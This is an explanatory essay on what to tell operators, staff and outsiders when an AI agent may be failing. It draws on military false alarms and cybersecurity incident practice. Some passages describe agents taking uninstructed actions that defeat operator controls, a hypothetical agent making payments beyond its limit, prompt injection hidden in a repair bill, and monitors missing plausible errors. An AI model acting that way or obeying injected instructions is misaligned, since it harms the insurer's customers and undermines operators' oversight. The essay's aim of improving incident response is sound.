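# What operators of AI systems need to be told during incidents and alerts

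## Who needs information when an AI system may be failing

Incident communication means deciding what to tell people when a system they run, use or depend on may be going wrong. It has become a practical concern in AI because organisations now let AI systems act inside other software, where they send messages, change records and spend money. When one of these systems seems to misbehave, someone has to decide what to tell the staff who supervise it, the people who test it, its customers, and anyone else whose computers it may have affected. They often have to decide within the hour, usually before anyone knows the cause.

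Telling people that an AI system may be failing is part of incident response. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, defined incident response in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) as the coordinated process of containing an incident, mitigating it and recovering from it. The Forum separates this from incident reporting, the formal notice that a company sends to a public authority after the event. Response happens in real time and requires information to travel in several directions. A report goes only from the company to the authority, so a company can file one on time without warning the clerk who is approving the system's next payment.

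### The people around the system

The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a product or organisation. These are often different companies, and sometimes a third company builds a product on the developer's model and sells it to the deployer. The deployer's operators are the people or teams who run the system and can act on it, for example by pausing it or checking its output. Frontline staff are the operators who deal with its output or alerts hour by hour. Users rely on what the system produces and may have no control over it except to stop using it. Red teamers attack or stress-test a system, with permission, to find its failures. An outside party is a person or organisation that did not choose to use the system but is affected by it.

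Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as producing text, to handle claims. The agent takes 20,000 actions a day. It requests documents, updates files, writes to claimants and repair garages, and pays small claims. A monitor, which is a separate program, checks these actions and flags suspicious ones for the claims handlers. The insurer rents the underlying model from a developer, which releases an update to it at 09:00 one morning. Later that morning, flags arrive faster than usual, and a claims handler notices two letters that cite the wrong policy clause. The cause may be the update, the monitor, an unusual batch of claims, or chance.

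| Role | In the insurer's case | What they are best placed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that built the model | Withdraw or repair the update for every customer |
| Deployer | The insurer's managers and engineers | Stop the agent, or cut its access to payments |
| Frontline staff | Claims handlers | Check a letter against the claim file and hold it back |
| Users | Policyholders dealing with the agent | Stop relying on its answers and report errors |
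| Red teamers | Testers whom the insurer or developer has hired | Provoke the failure on purpose and find its trigger |
| Outside parties | Garages, clinics, the other driver in a crash | Secure their own systems and contest wrong decisions |

No group on this list can handle an incident alone. The developer can restore yesterday's model but needs the claims handlers, who cannot change the model, to say which letters the insurer posted this morning. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the European Union's AI Act, makes the more general point that model providers usually have more technical expertise and resources, while deployers better understand where and how people use the system. The article also warns that suppliers of other software have pushed the management of risk onto end users who had little practical control. An incident message can do the same if it asks policyholders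 to "be careful" with an agent whose errors they cannot spot.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, divide the tasks in a security incident in much the same way. Deployers may need to disable affected applications. Providers can roll a model back to a version they know to be safe, revoke access to it, or restrict what its agents can do. Organisations that attackers have targeted need guidance on detecting the attack and on working with police or regulators. The hand-offs between them remain unsettled, at least in the United States. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST, in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify. (NIST is the US standards agency. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use in such documents for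 AI.)

Outside parties have the weakest position, since they may not know that an AI system was involved. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies concerned made to the US securities regulator. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In one case, which began in November 2024, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. Google's parent company had not disclosed that kind of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Securities filings are written for investors, so the low figure does not prove that companies failed to tell the injured parties. But these filings are one of the few compulsory public records, and an outside party who waits for them will probably learn nothing from them.

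### Incidents, near misses and alerts

An alert is a message, usually automatic, that something may be wrong and needs attention. The insurer's flags are alerts, and some will be false. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what it was instructed or permitted to do. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not.

This definition of an incident combines two ideas that official usage tends to separate. Allmendinger and colleagues use the first, which is based on harm. They count an event as an incident if an AI system has directly or indirectly caused harm. European law has no general definition of an incident. The AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", as the European Commission noted in its draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025).

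The second idea is control. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures that set the limits of the agent's task or keep humans able to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act that way. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if nobody outside the organisation notices any effect. A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a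 reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies (NSA is the US signals-intelligence agency, CISA the civilian cybersecurity one) compare this with the older US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, along with breaches of security rules. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, rather than the target as in a cybersecurity incident. A single event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But an agent can also make unauthorised payments, send unauthorised messages or move physical machinery without breaking into anything. Raunak and Cihon (2026), at NIST, make a similar distinction in *AI Incident Management* between attacks on AI and harm caused by AI, though they also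 include deliberate misuse by people in the second category.

If the insurer's agent pays a claim above the insurer's limit without being told to, that is a control incident. If a claims handler catches the payment before it leaves, it is a near miss. A fraudster might also hide an instruction to pay in a repair bill, which the agent then obeys. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The three agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, because an attacker instructed it, and would not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. The agent might also misread a policy and refuse a valid claim, leaving a policyholder out of pocket even though it acted within its permissions.

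All of these are incidents in the wider sense, but they call for different messages. During an attack, the attacker may be watching to see what the insurer has noticed. A control incident may involve no adversary, and the urgent questions are what the agent did, to whom, and whether it is still doing it. At eleven in the morning, the insurer has a pile of flags and two strange letters, and it cannot tell which kind of incident it is facing.

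### Why early descriptions go wrong

AI models can respond differently to the same input. An agent given the same claim file twice, for example, can produce a correct letter the first time and a wrong one an hour later. One wrong letter is therefore only weak evidence of a new fault, and an engineer may be unable to reproduce the error even when a fault exists. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, this nondeterminism and the capacity to act autonomously set AI incidents apart from established cybersecurity practice. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) adds that a system's behaviour depends closely on the setting and data it works with, and that faults can enter at many points, including a data update, a retraining or the response to an earlier incident. It also notes that observers often cannot work out why a system did what it did.

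In early March 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began to investigate complaints that its programming agent, Claude Code, had got worse. It eventually traced them to three separate changes, described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse.

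Each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. At first Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the faults. The 26 March bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing. Two unrelated experiments then helped to hide it from the company's engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic believes the bug also made users' allowances run out faster than expected, which users had reported as a separate problem.

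Writing worse code is a milder failure than breaking into someone's network, and a more dramatic failure might well be easier to notice. But on 30 March nobody at the company could have written an accurate message about the cause. Somebody could have listed what had changed and when, and that list would have included two of the three causes. The insurer is in the same position. It knows the update happened at 09:00, but it can only guess that the update caused the problem.

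The developer also sees less than outsiders tend to assume. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's account of an earlier run of bugs, when its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not sent in as feedback. In the 2026 case, Anthropic said that users made the repair possible by supplying specific, reproducible examples. So the users a company might think of as the audience for its messages may have evidence that it lacks.

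AI output can also be wrong but look fine. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. An invented citation has the same form as a real one, so only someone who looks it up will find that it is fake. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) connect this to the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel's view that failures can emerge from the ordinary variability of many steps even when no single part breaks. A plausible but wrong output can pass through review, publication and decision while every step works as intended. At the insurer, a letter with the wrong clause has correct grammar, the right name and a valid claim number, so the monitor may pass it, and so may the claims handler, who has no reason to read more closely than usual.

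Popchanovska and colleagues also draw on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, each level of an organisation sends instructions down and receives feedback from below, and accidents happen when safety limits are missing or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late. On this view, telling the claims handlers about the update is itself a safety measure, because it changes what they look for and therefore what they report.

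### Compartmentalization and broad disclosure

There are two broad approaches to sharing information about a possible failure. Compartmentalization means giving each person only the information judged necessary for their own task. The main reason for it is that each additional person who knows of a weakness might leak or exploit it. Broad disclosure means telling everyone who might be affected or able to help, including about what is still uncertain. The main reason for it is that people cannot protect themselves or contribute what they know if they are unaware of the problem.

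To guard AI laboratories against spies and disloyal insiders, Gekker and colleagues recommend a strict "need-to-know" rule, with technical barriers that keep even vetted staff away from information beyond their role. For incidents, near misses and defensive lessons, they want companies and government to share information through trusted channels, because a failure that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. They recommend that these channels put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness, though with access tiers and rules on handling. The two recommendations are consistent because a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) are a different kind of information from the news that this morning's update may be producing bad letters.

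A company's silence does harm even when it is working hard on the problem. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reported that users of Claude Code assumed the problem was their own during the seven weeks before Anthropic's explanation, and argued that silence amplifies speculation. Anthropic had given its reasons for the first of the three changes in a notice inside the product, so "silence" is too strong a word for that one. The criticism is fair for the other two, and programmers who blame their own instructions do not file bug reports.

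At the insurer, one person, the incident commander, directs the response and decides who is told what. If the commander shared the suspicion only with a few engineers and their contact at the developer, the claims handlers would keep approving letters at their usual pace. Telling everyone might alarm thousands of policyholders over two letters and reveal to a fraudster that the monitor is struggling to keep up. The commander can send different messages to different groups. For example, the commander could immediately tell the claims handlers that an update went out at 09:00 and that some letters since then have cited the wrong clause, without telling them how the monitor works or which of its checks an attacker could get past.

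## What military incidents show about restricting information

Armed forces have relied on automatic warning and weapon systems since the 1960s, and several failures of these systems led to public inquiries. The inquiries are useful because they record what the operator knew and what others knew but had not passed on. They also concern organisations with good reasons for keeping secrets.

### Need-to-know and mission command

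Governments compartmentalize information through a need-to-know rule. Executive Order 13526, which set the US rules in 2009, requires more than a security clearance to read a secret document. Someone must also determine that the person needs that particular information for an authorised government task. For example, even the highest clearance does not entitle a submarine officer to the names of spies.

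The need-to-know rule protects plans, weaknesses and sources. Even a dull intercepted radio message has to be kept secret, because an enemy who learns that it has been read will change the code. The rule also limits how much one spy or careless person can give away, and a short list of readers makes a leak easier to trace. However, somebody has to decide in advance which facts a task will require. This is easy for routine tasks, but when something unexpected happens, the person doing the work may need a fact that nobody had thought relevant.

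Under mission command, a commander prepares subordinates for the unexpected by telling them the purpose of an order as well as the order itself, and by leaving them much of the choice of method. The practice grew out of the Prussian and German armies, and the US Army adopted it as its general approach to command in its 2019 doctrine, *ADP 6-0*. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a supply column can cross. If the column takes another road, the company can leave the bridge and help elsewhere, whereas it would have stayed until noon if it had been told only to hold the bridge.

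An officer can explain the purpose of an order without revealing secret sources, so an army can follow both principles at once. The two can still conflict, because an enemy would often like to know the purpose too. In the cases below, though, the people at the console mostly lacked more basic information: whether an exercise was under way, what other sensors showed, or what mistakes their own system tended to make.

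### Whether an exercise is under way

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian organisation that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass raid on North America. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, explains that someone had inadvertently fed a test scenario into the live warning computers. NORAD convened a threat assessment conference, an emergency call that brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no launches, and stood down.

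GAO did not establish what the duty officers knew about testing on the system, but it blamed the failure on procedural errors. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software, so that test data no longer passed through the live computers.

A separate site does not help when an exercise is meant to test the people on duty. In January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of a ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) sets out the sequence of events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

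| Time | What happened on 13 January 2018 |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | Shifts change. The outgoing supervisor tells the incoming one about a missile drill, but the incoming supervisor thinks it is for the outgoing shift |
| 8:05 | The outgoing supervisor, posing as US Pacific Command, plays a recorded message to three warning officers on the new shift |
| 8:07 | One of them sends a live alert to the public |
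| 8:08 | That officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert has gone out |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | The director tells Pacific Command that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels retransmission, which does not send an all-clear |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | The governor, who had not known the password to his Twitter account, passes the correction on |
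| 8:30 | The agency calls the federal emergency agency about using the alert systems for a correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction to phones and broadcasters |

The outgoing supervisor deliberately ran the drill at the shift change, without notice, to train the officers at a difficult moment. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it included "this is not a drill", a line from the script for a real attack. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing that line but not the word "exercise". Colleagues in the same room heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not rule out that the officer had picked the wrong menu item by mistake. In its final report, quoted in the Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the FCC accepted that the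 officer had believed the attack was real.

The outgoing supervisor had therefore kept the exercise secret from the officers, and had tried but failed to tell the one person who should have been watching them. The agency had also made confusion more likely. It had run six missile drills in eight days, according to the broadcaster KSL, and its software used the same screen, login and confirmation question for live alerts and tests.

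Afterwards the agency decided that supervisors must have advance notice of every drill, though drills can still surprise warning officers. The agency also began to require two officers to approve every alert or test, which may matter more. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee on the FCC's behalf that only the sender had thought the threat was real, so a second approval would have stopped the alert. The FCC also advised agencies to stop using "this is not a drill" in exercises, according to *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (Associated Press, 2018).

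The slow correction was a separate failure. The agency's director knew within two minutes that the alert was false, but the public waited 38 minutes for a correction through the same channel. The agency had never considered that it might issue a false alert and had no correction ready to send, though it has since written one.

### What other sensors show

NORAD's system failed again seven months after the test-data alarm. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reconstructed for the Senate what each command post saw. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. SAC sent its bomber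 crews to start their engines anyway, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command centre also received signs of an attack, which did not match SAC's.

A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment had caused all of this. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what their system was transmitting.

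Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and some of the radars, which sent their data directly to every command post, had detected nothing. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different figures. The officers could discover that the figures differed only by talking to each other, because NORAD did not know what it was sending and SAC did not know what the Pentagon was receiving.

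Telling everyone caused problems even in this incident. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no attack. Such a conference sets off other preparations, so Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced the error, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater do not say whether NORAD had warned SAC about the test.

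NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format to check its lines. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now the officer would first compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds under most conditions. GAO thought that the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Hart and Goldwater said the June incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. The weakness that both could cite remained in 1985, when GAO reported that false events were still occurring and that computers at different command posts still did not process data identically.

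The crew of a US Patriot battery in Kuwait had far less information to compare in March 2003. Patriot is an air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire on them with little human involvement. On the night of 22 March, it classified a British Tornado returning to base from Iraq as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen was heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

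The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the British inquiry. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for aircraft without IFF, but the aircrew could follow them only if they knew their IFF had failed. The procedures for returning aircraft did not allow for the position of the Patriot batteries.

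According to the inquiry, a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found the same isolation across the force. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because air defence systems lacked the data-sharing links that people tended to assume existed.

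Rules and habits can isolate people as missing equipment isolated the Patriot crew. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they kept FBI investigators from learning facts that others in the government already had. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes a June 2001 meeting in New York with FBI agents investigating the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*. An FBI analyst showed the agents photographs of suspected al-Qaeda members in Malaysia but did not pass on intelligence reports about the men, because there were limits on sharing those reports with criminal investigators. A CIA analyst at the meeting volunteered nothing and later said that CIA analysts had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The CIA had known since January 2000 that one of the men, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa. The FBI began to look for him in late August 2001, two weeks before he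 took part in the hijackings.

The Commission found that the people involved had misunderstood the rules on sharing. It also criticised the need-to-know principle itself, for assuming that an agency can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Officials risked punishment if they shared too much, and gained little by sharing. The Commission recommended that agencies write each report first in its most shareable form and keep the details of the source separate, so that more people could read at least part of it. It claimed only that sharing might have stopped the attacks.

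### What mistakes the system tends to make

The Patriot crews also lacked information about their own system. After the shootdowns, the Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, how it had got into this position. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying what it tracked. The developers had not fully fixed the problem in software, and information about it had not reached operator training or battle procedures. Users either never heard about the problem or took little effective action. The Defense Science Board similarly complained that IFF's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise" after many training exercises.

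The Army had instead taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. According to the British inquiry, their training focused on generic threats and included little about the weapons Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also generic, covering weapons from around the world, and were broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. A crew that knew this might have waited, and the inquiry thought Patriot would then probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on officers who had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

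After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had the Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a launcher fires at a threatening track as soon as it is ready. The first available launcher fired and shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

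The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The director also did not explain the purpose of the order. Had the director said "get ready, but do not fire until I confirm", the crews could have noticed that their settings made waiting impossible, though perhaps not in time. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

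Stanislav Petrov knew his warning system well. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the early hours of 26 September 1983, when tension with the West was high and Petrov was the commander on duty at a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow. The satellite system reported a handful of US missiles. Petrov was also a software engineer, and according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) he spent most of his time adjusting the system's software. The Soviet Union had put the system into service the year before, although it was not fully ready. Petrov knew this because he worked on the system, but a duty officer from another department might not have known.

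Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and he doubted the satellites. The more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Investigators later found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. RFE/RL reported that Petrov's superiors questioned him, praised him, and then reprimanded him over his paperwork. He thought the faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

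Much of this story rests on Petrov's own account, and popular versions exaggerate how much depended on him. The Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so a different report might not have led to a launch. Petrov's reasoning could also have led him to dismiss a real attack, since people who know that a system is unreliable may ignore a true warning. Laboratory research on trust in automated aids has examined this risk.

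Some military accidents also give reason to fix the system before informing the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot shootdowns and other accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. One example is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed 10 sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. Hawley's account of Patriot partly supports this view. In automatic mode, operators had few chances to intervene, so a crew that knew about a flaw might have had no good way to act on it. The Defense Science Board wanted changes to the software and displays as well as to training.

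### What restriction protects

The information sharing that followed the September 11 attacks had its own drawbacks. The State Department put its diplomatic cables on a classified network used by a very large number of military and civilian staff. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave about 250,000 of the cables to WikiLeaks, and the State Department cut off the network's access to its cable database.

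In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who maintained computer systems, posted classified documents to an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit had encouraged support staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, a practice the unit called "know your why". The inspector general judged this improper because the briefings contained more classified detail than that purpose required and made people less sure when to question a colleague's need to know. The unit had applied mission command carelessly. The technicians needed to know that analysts depended on the network, and they could have understood that without reading an analyst's report.

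Secrecy can also protect the people it leaves uninformed. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies kept the place and date from most of the invasion force, because one talkative soldier could have brought German reserves to the beaches. Officers briefed the troops in detail, with maps and models, once they were sealed in camps near the coast and could no longer give the plan away. The plan stayed secret, and the troops still learned it before they had to act on it.

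Too much information can also be a problem. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine NORAD conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 about harmless events, such as a sensor detecting heat that did not come from a missile, or a change in a sensor's position. Another 147 concerned possible threats to North America. NORAD's duty officers and their counterparts handled nearly all of these themselves and called in more senior people only four times. If they had called in senior officers every time, those officers would have had little attention left for the alarms that mattered.

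### How far the cases apply to AI systems

Inquiries follow failures, and an operation that goes well because a secret was kept doesn't lead to one, so the published record cannot show how often restricting information helps and how often it harms. Patriot crews also had successes in 2003, when they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and none of the missiles did any damage. The habit of firing early and trusting the computer may have contributed to both this result and the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so many that even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually.

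Most of these cases involved no secrecy rule. NORAD's staff lacked a display, the Patriot battery was waiting for a shipment, and the Army failed to turn its test results into training. Someone deliberately withheld information only in the New York and Hawaii cases. The cases are good evidence that operators make worse decisions without context, but weaker evidence that need-to-know rules are to blame. A company could abolish every such rule and still leave its frontline staff uninformed, unless someone has the job of passing test results to them.

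The insurer's claims handlers have more time than a Patriot crew. The crew had a minute, so they had to know anything useful already. A claims handler can hold a letter back for an hour and ask somebody about it, so a colleague they can reach by telephone may help them more than a thorough briefing in advance.

In other ways the handlers are worse off than the officers of June 1980, who could see that the data were nonsense and could check them against satellites and radars. An AI agent's mistakes usually look reasonable, and a monitor that uses the same model may repeat them. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. Patriot's criteria were at least fixed rules, which engineers could have explained to the crews. Nobody can write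 a complete list of an AI model's weaknesses, and an update may change them.

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives them clear feedback on the system's status. Status feedback covers only part of the information the Patriot crews lacked. A screen can correctly show that a battery is in automatic mode, but the crew may still not know that the computer sometimes mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

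That sort of knowledge is also the hardest to share safely. Leaked news of an ongoing exercise does little harm, and a sensor reading is soon out of date. But a description of what makes the insurer's monitor fail would help a fraudster as much as a claims handler until someone repaired the fault. Cybersecurity teams face this problem whenever they find a flaw in software that other people are using. They often respond with an embargo, an agreement among those who know about the flaw to keep it private until a fix is ready.

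## How cybersecurity teams decide who learns what

An embargo can fail because someone who hears about the flaw does not know whom they may tell. To prevent this, cybersecurity teams label the message itself, usually with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol.

### Labels for sharing

The sender decides who should have the information, then picks the label that permits sharing it with them. In an email, the label goes at the start of the subject line. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains what a recipient may do at each level.

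| Label | Whom the recipient may tell | Example from the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else | On a call, the developer tells the incident commander which errors the monitor misses |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues in the same organisation who need to know | The developer explains how to cut the agent's access to payments |
| TLP:AMBER | Those colleagues, and clients who need to know | A security firm warns the insurer, which may warn a subsidiary whose security it runs |
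| TLP:GREEN | Peers in the wider community, but not through public channels | The insurer describes the failure to other insurers' security teams |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The insurer posts a notice on its website |

AMBER is easy to misread because "clients" means people who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, which excludes the insurer's policyholders and repair garages. If the developer marks a warning AMBER, the insurer needs the developer's permission before passing it to a garage. The insurer can still hold back a suspicious payment to that garage, because CISA lets recipients use even AMBER+STRICT information to protect outsiders, provided they do not share the information with those outsiders.

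TLP is not legally binding and does not override a legal duty to disclose. Listeners should treat anything said without a label as CLEAR, so a commander who briefs people by telephone has to state the level aloud. The labels limit how widely a message may be shared but do not ensure that it reaches a claims handler who needs it. A nervous sender can also mark everything RED.

### Running the response

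The main US guidance on handling incidents is NIST's Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes four kinds of communication. Coordination is communication among the people with a role in the response. Notification means formally telling affected customers, employees, partners or regulators what has happened. Public communication includes answering journalists. Information sharing means warning other organisations, usually voluntarily. In AI security, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better information sharing second in importance, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage.

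Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation arrange in advance how it will reach affected parties, and write down who must be told what and when, from the first notice to regular updates. Senior leaders should receive regular reports on major incidents. Outsiders need a way to report a suspected incident, and staff should take their reports seriously. Responders should often share lessons as soon as they learn them, even before recovery is finished. During recovery, the organisation should update designated people on its progress, and its public updates should explain what it is doing to prevent a recurrence. It must also meet legal notification deadlines.

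NIST kept the guidance general because it judged that the technical details change too fast for one document. Nelson and colleagues ask organisations to share information "securely" and to restrict access to incident records. They give no rule for how much of the cause to reveal or for what to do when the organisation's normal channels are unsafe.

Those channels are often unsafe, since an intruder who has broken into a company's email can read the plan for removing them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that members of the Lapsus$ hacking group had joined their victims' crisis calls. In January 2024 it disclosed that Russian state hackers had broken into its executives' mailboxes and first looked for what Microsoft knew about the hackers themselves. CISA's ransomware guide therefore advises responders to use a separate channel, such as phone calls, so that intruders do not realise they have been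 detected.

A team has to prepare such a channel beforehand. It sets up accounts with another provider, independent of the company's login system, and keeps a paper list of phone numbers. When the team suspects an intrusion, the commander calls each member on a known number and gives them access. The team keeps sending routine messages on the old channel, because sudden silence would also warn the intruder. It then tries to shut off all the intruder's access at once.

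The insurer's agent may have access to shared mailboxes and claim files, so until the commander knows what the agent is doing, the response team should plan somewhere it cannot read. Claims handlers cannot read the plans there either, so someone has to tell them the parts they need.

### Embargoes

When someone finds a flaw in software that other people use, the usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

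1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor that makes the software, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, works out which products have it, and writes and tests a fix.
3. The vendor and finder agree on a publication date. They may tell a few others under embargo, such as large operators or companies that build the software into their own products.
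4. On that date the vendor publishes the fix and a description of the flaw, and everyone else starts installing the fix.

People who find a flaw usually set a deadline for making it public, so that a slow vendor cannot keep it secret indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, allows 90. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. The announcement leaves out technical details, so it tells users that a fix should be coming without telling attackers much more.

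The Heartbleed embargo of 2014 lasted about a week. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used for encryption. Anyone could send a server a malformed request and receive a piece of its memory, which might contain passwords or secret keys. Google reported the flaw on 1 April to OpenSSL's developers, who planned to publish a fix on 9 April. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, had found the same flaw, and Finland's cybersecurity centre told OpenSSL about it on 7 April. The developers thought two discoveries so close together made waiting riskier, and published that day.

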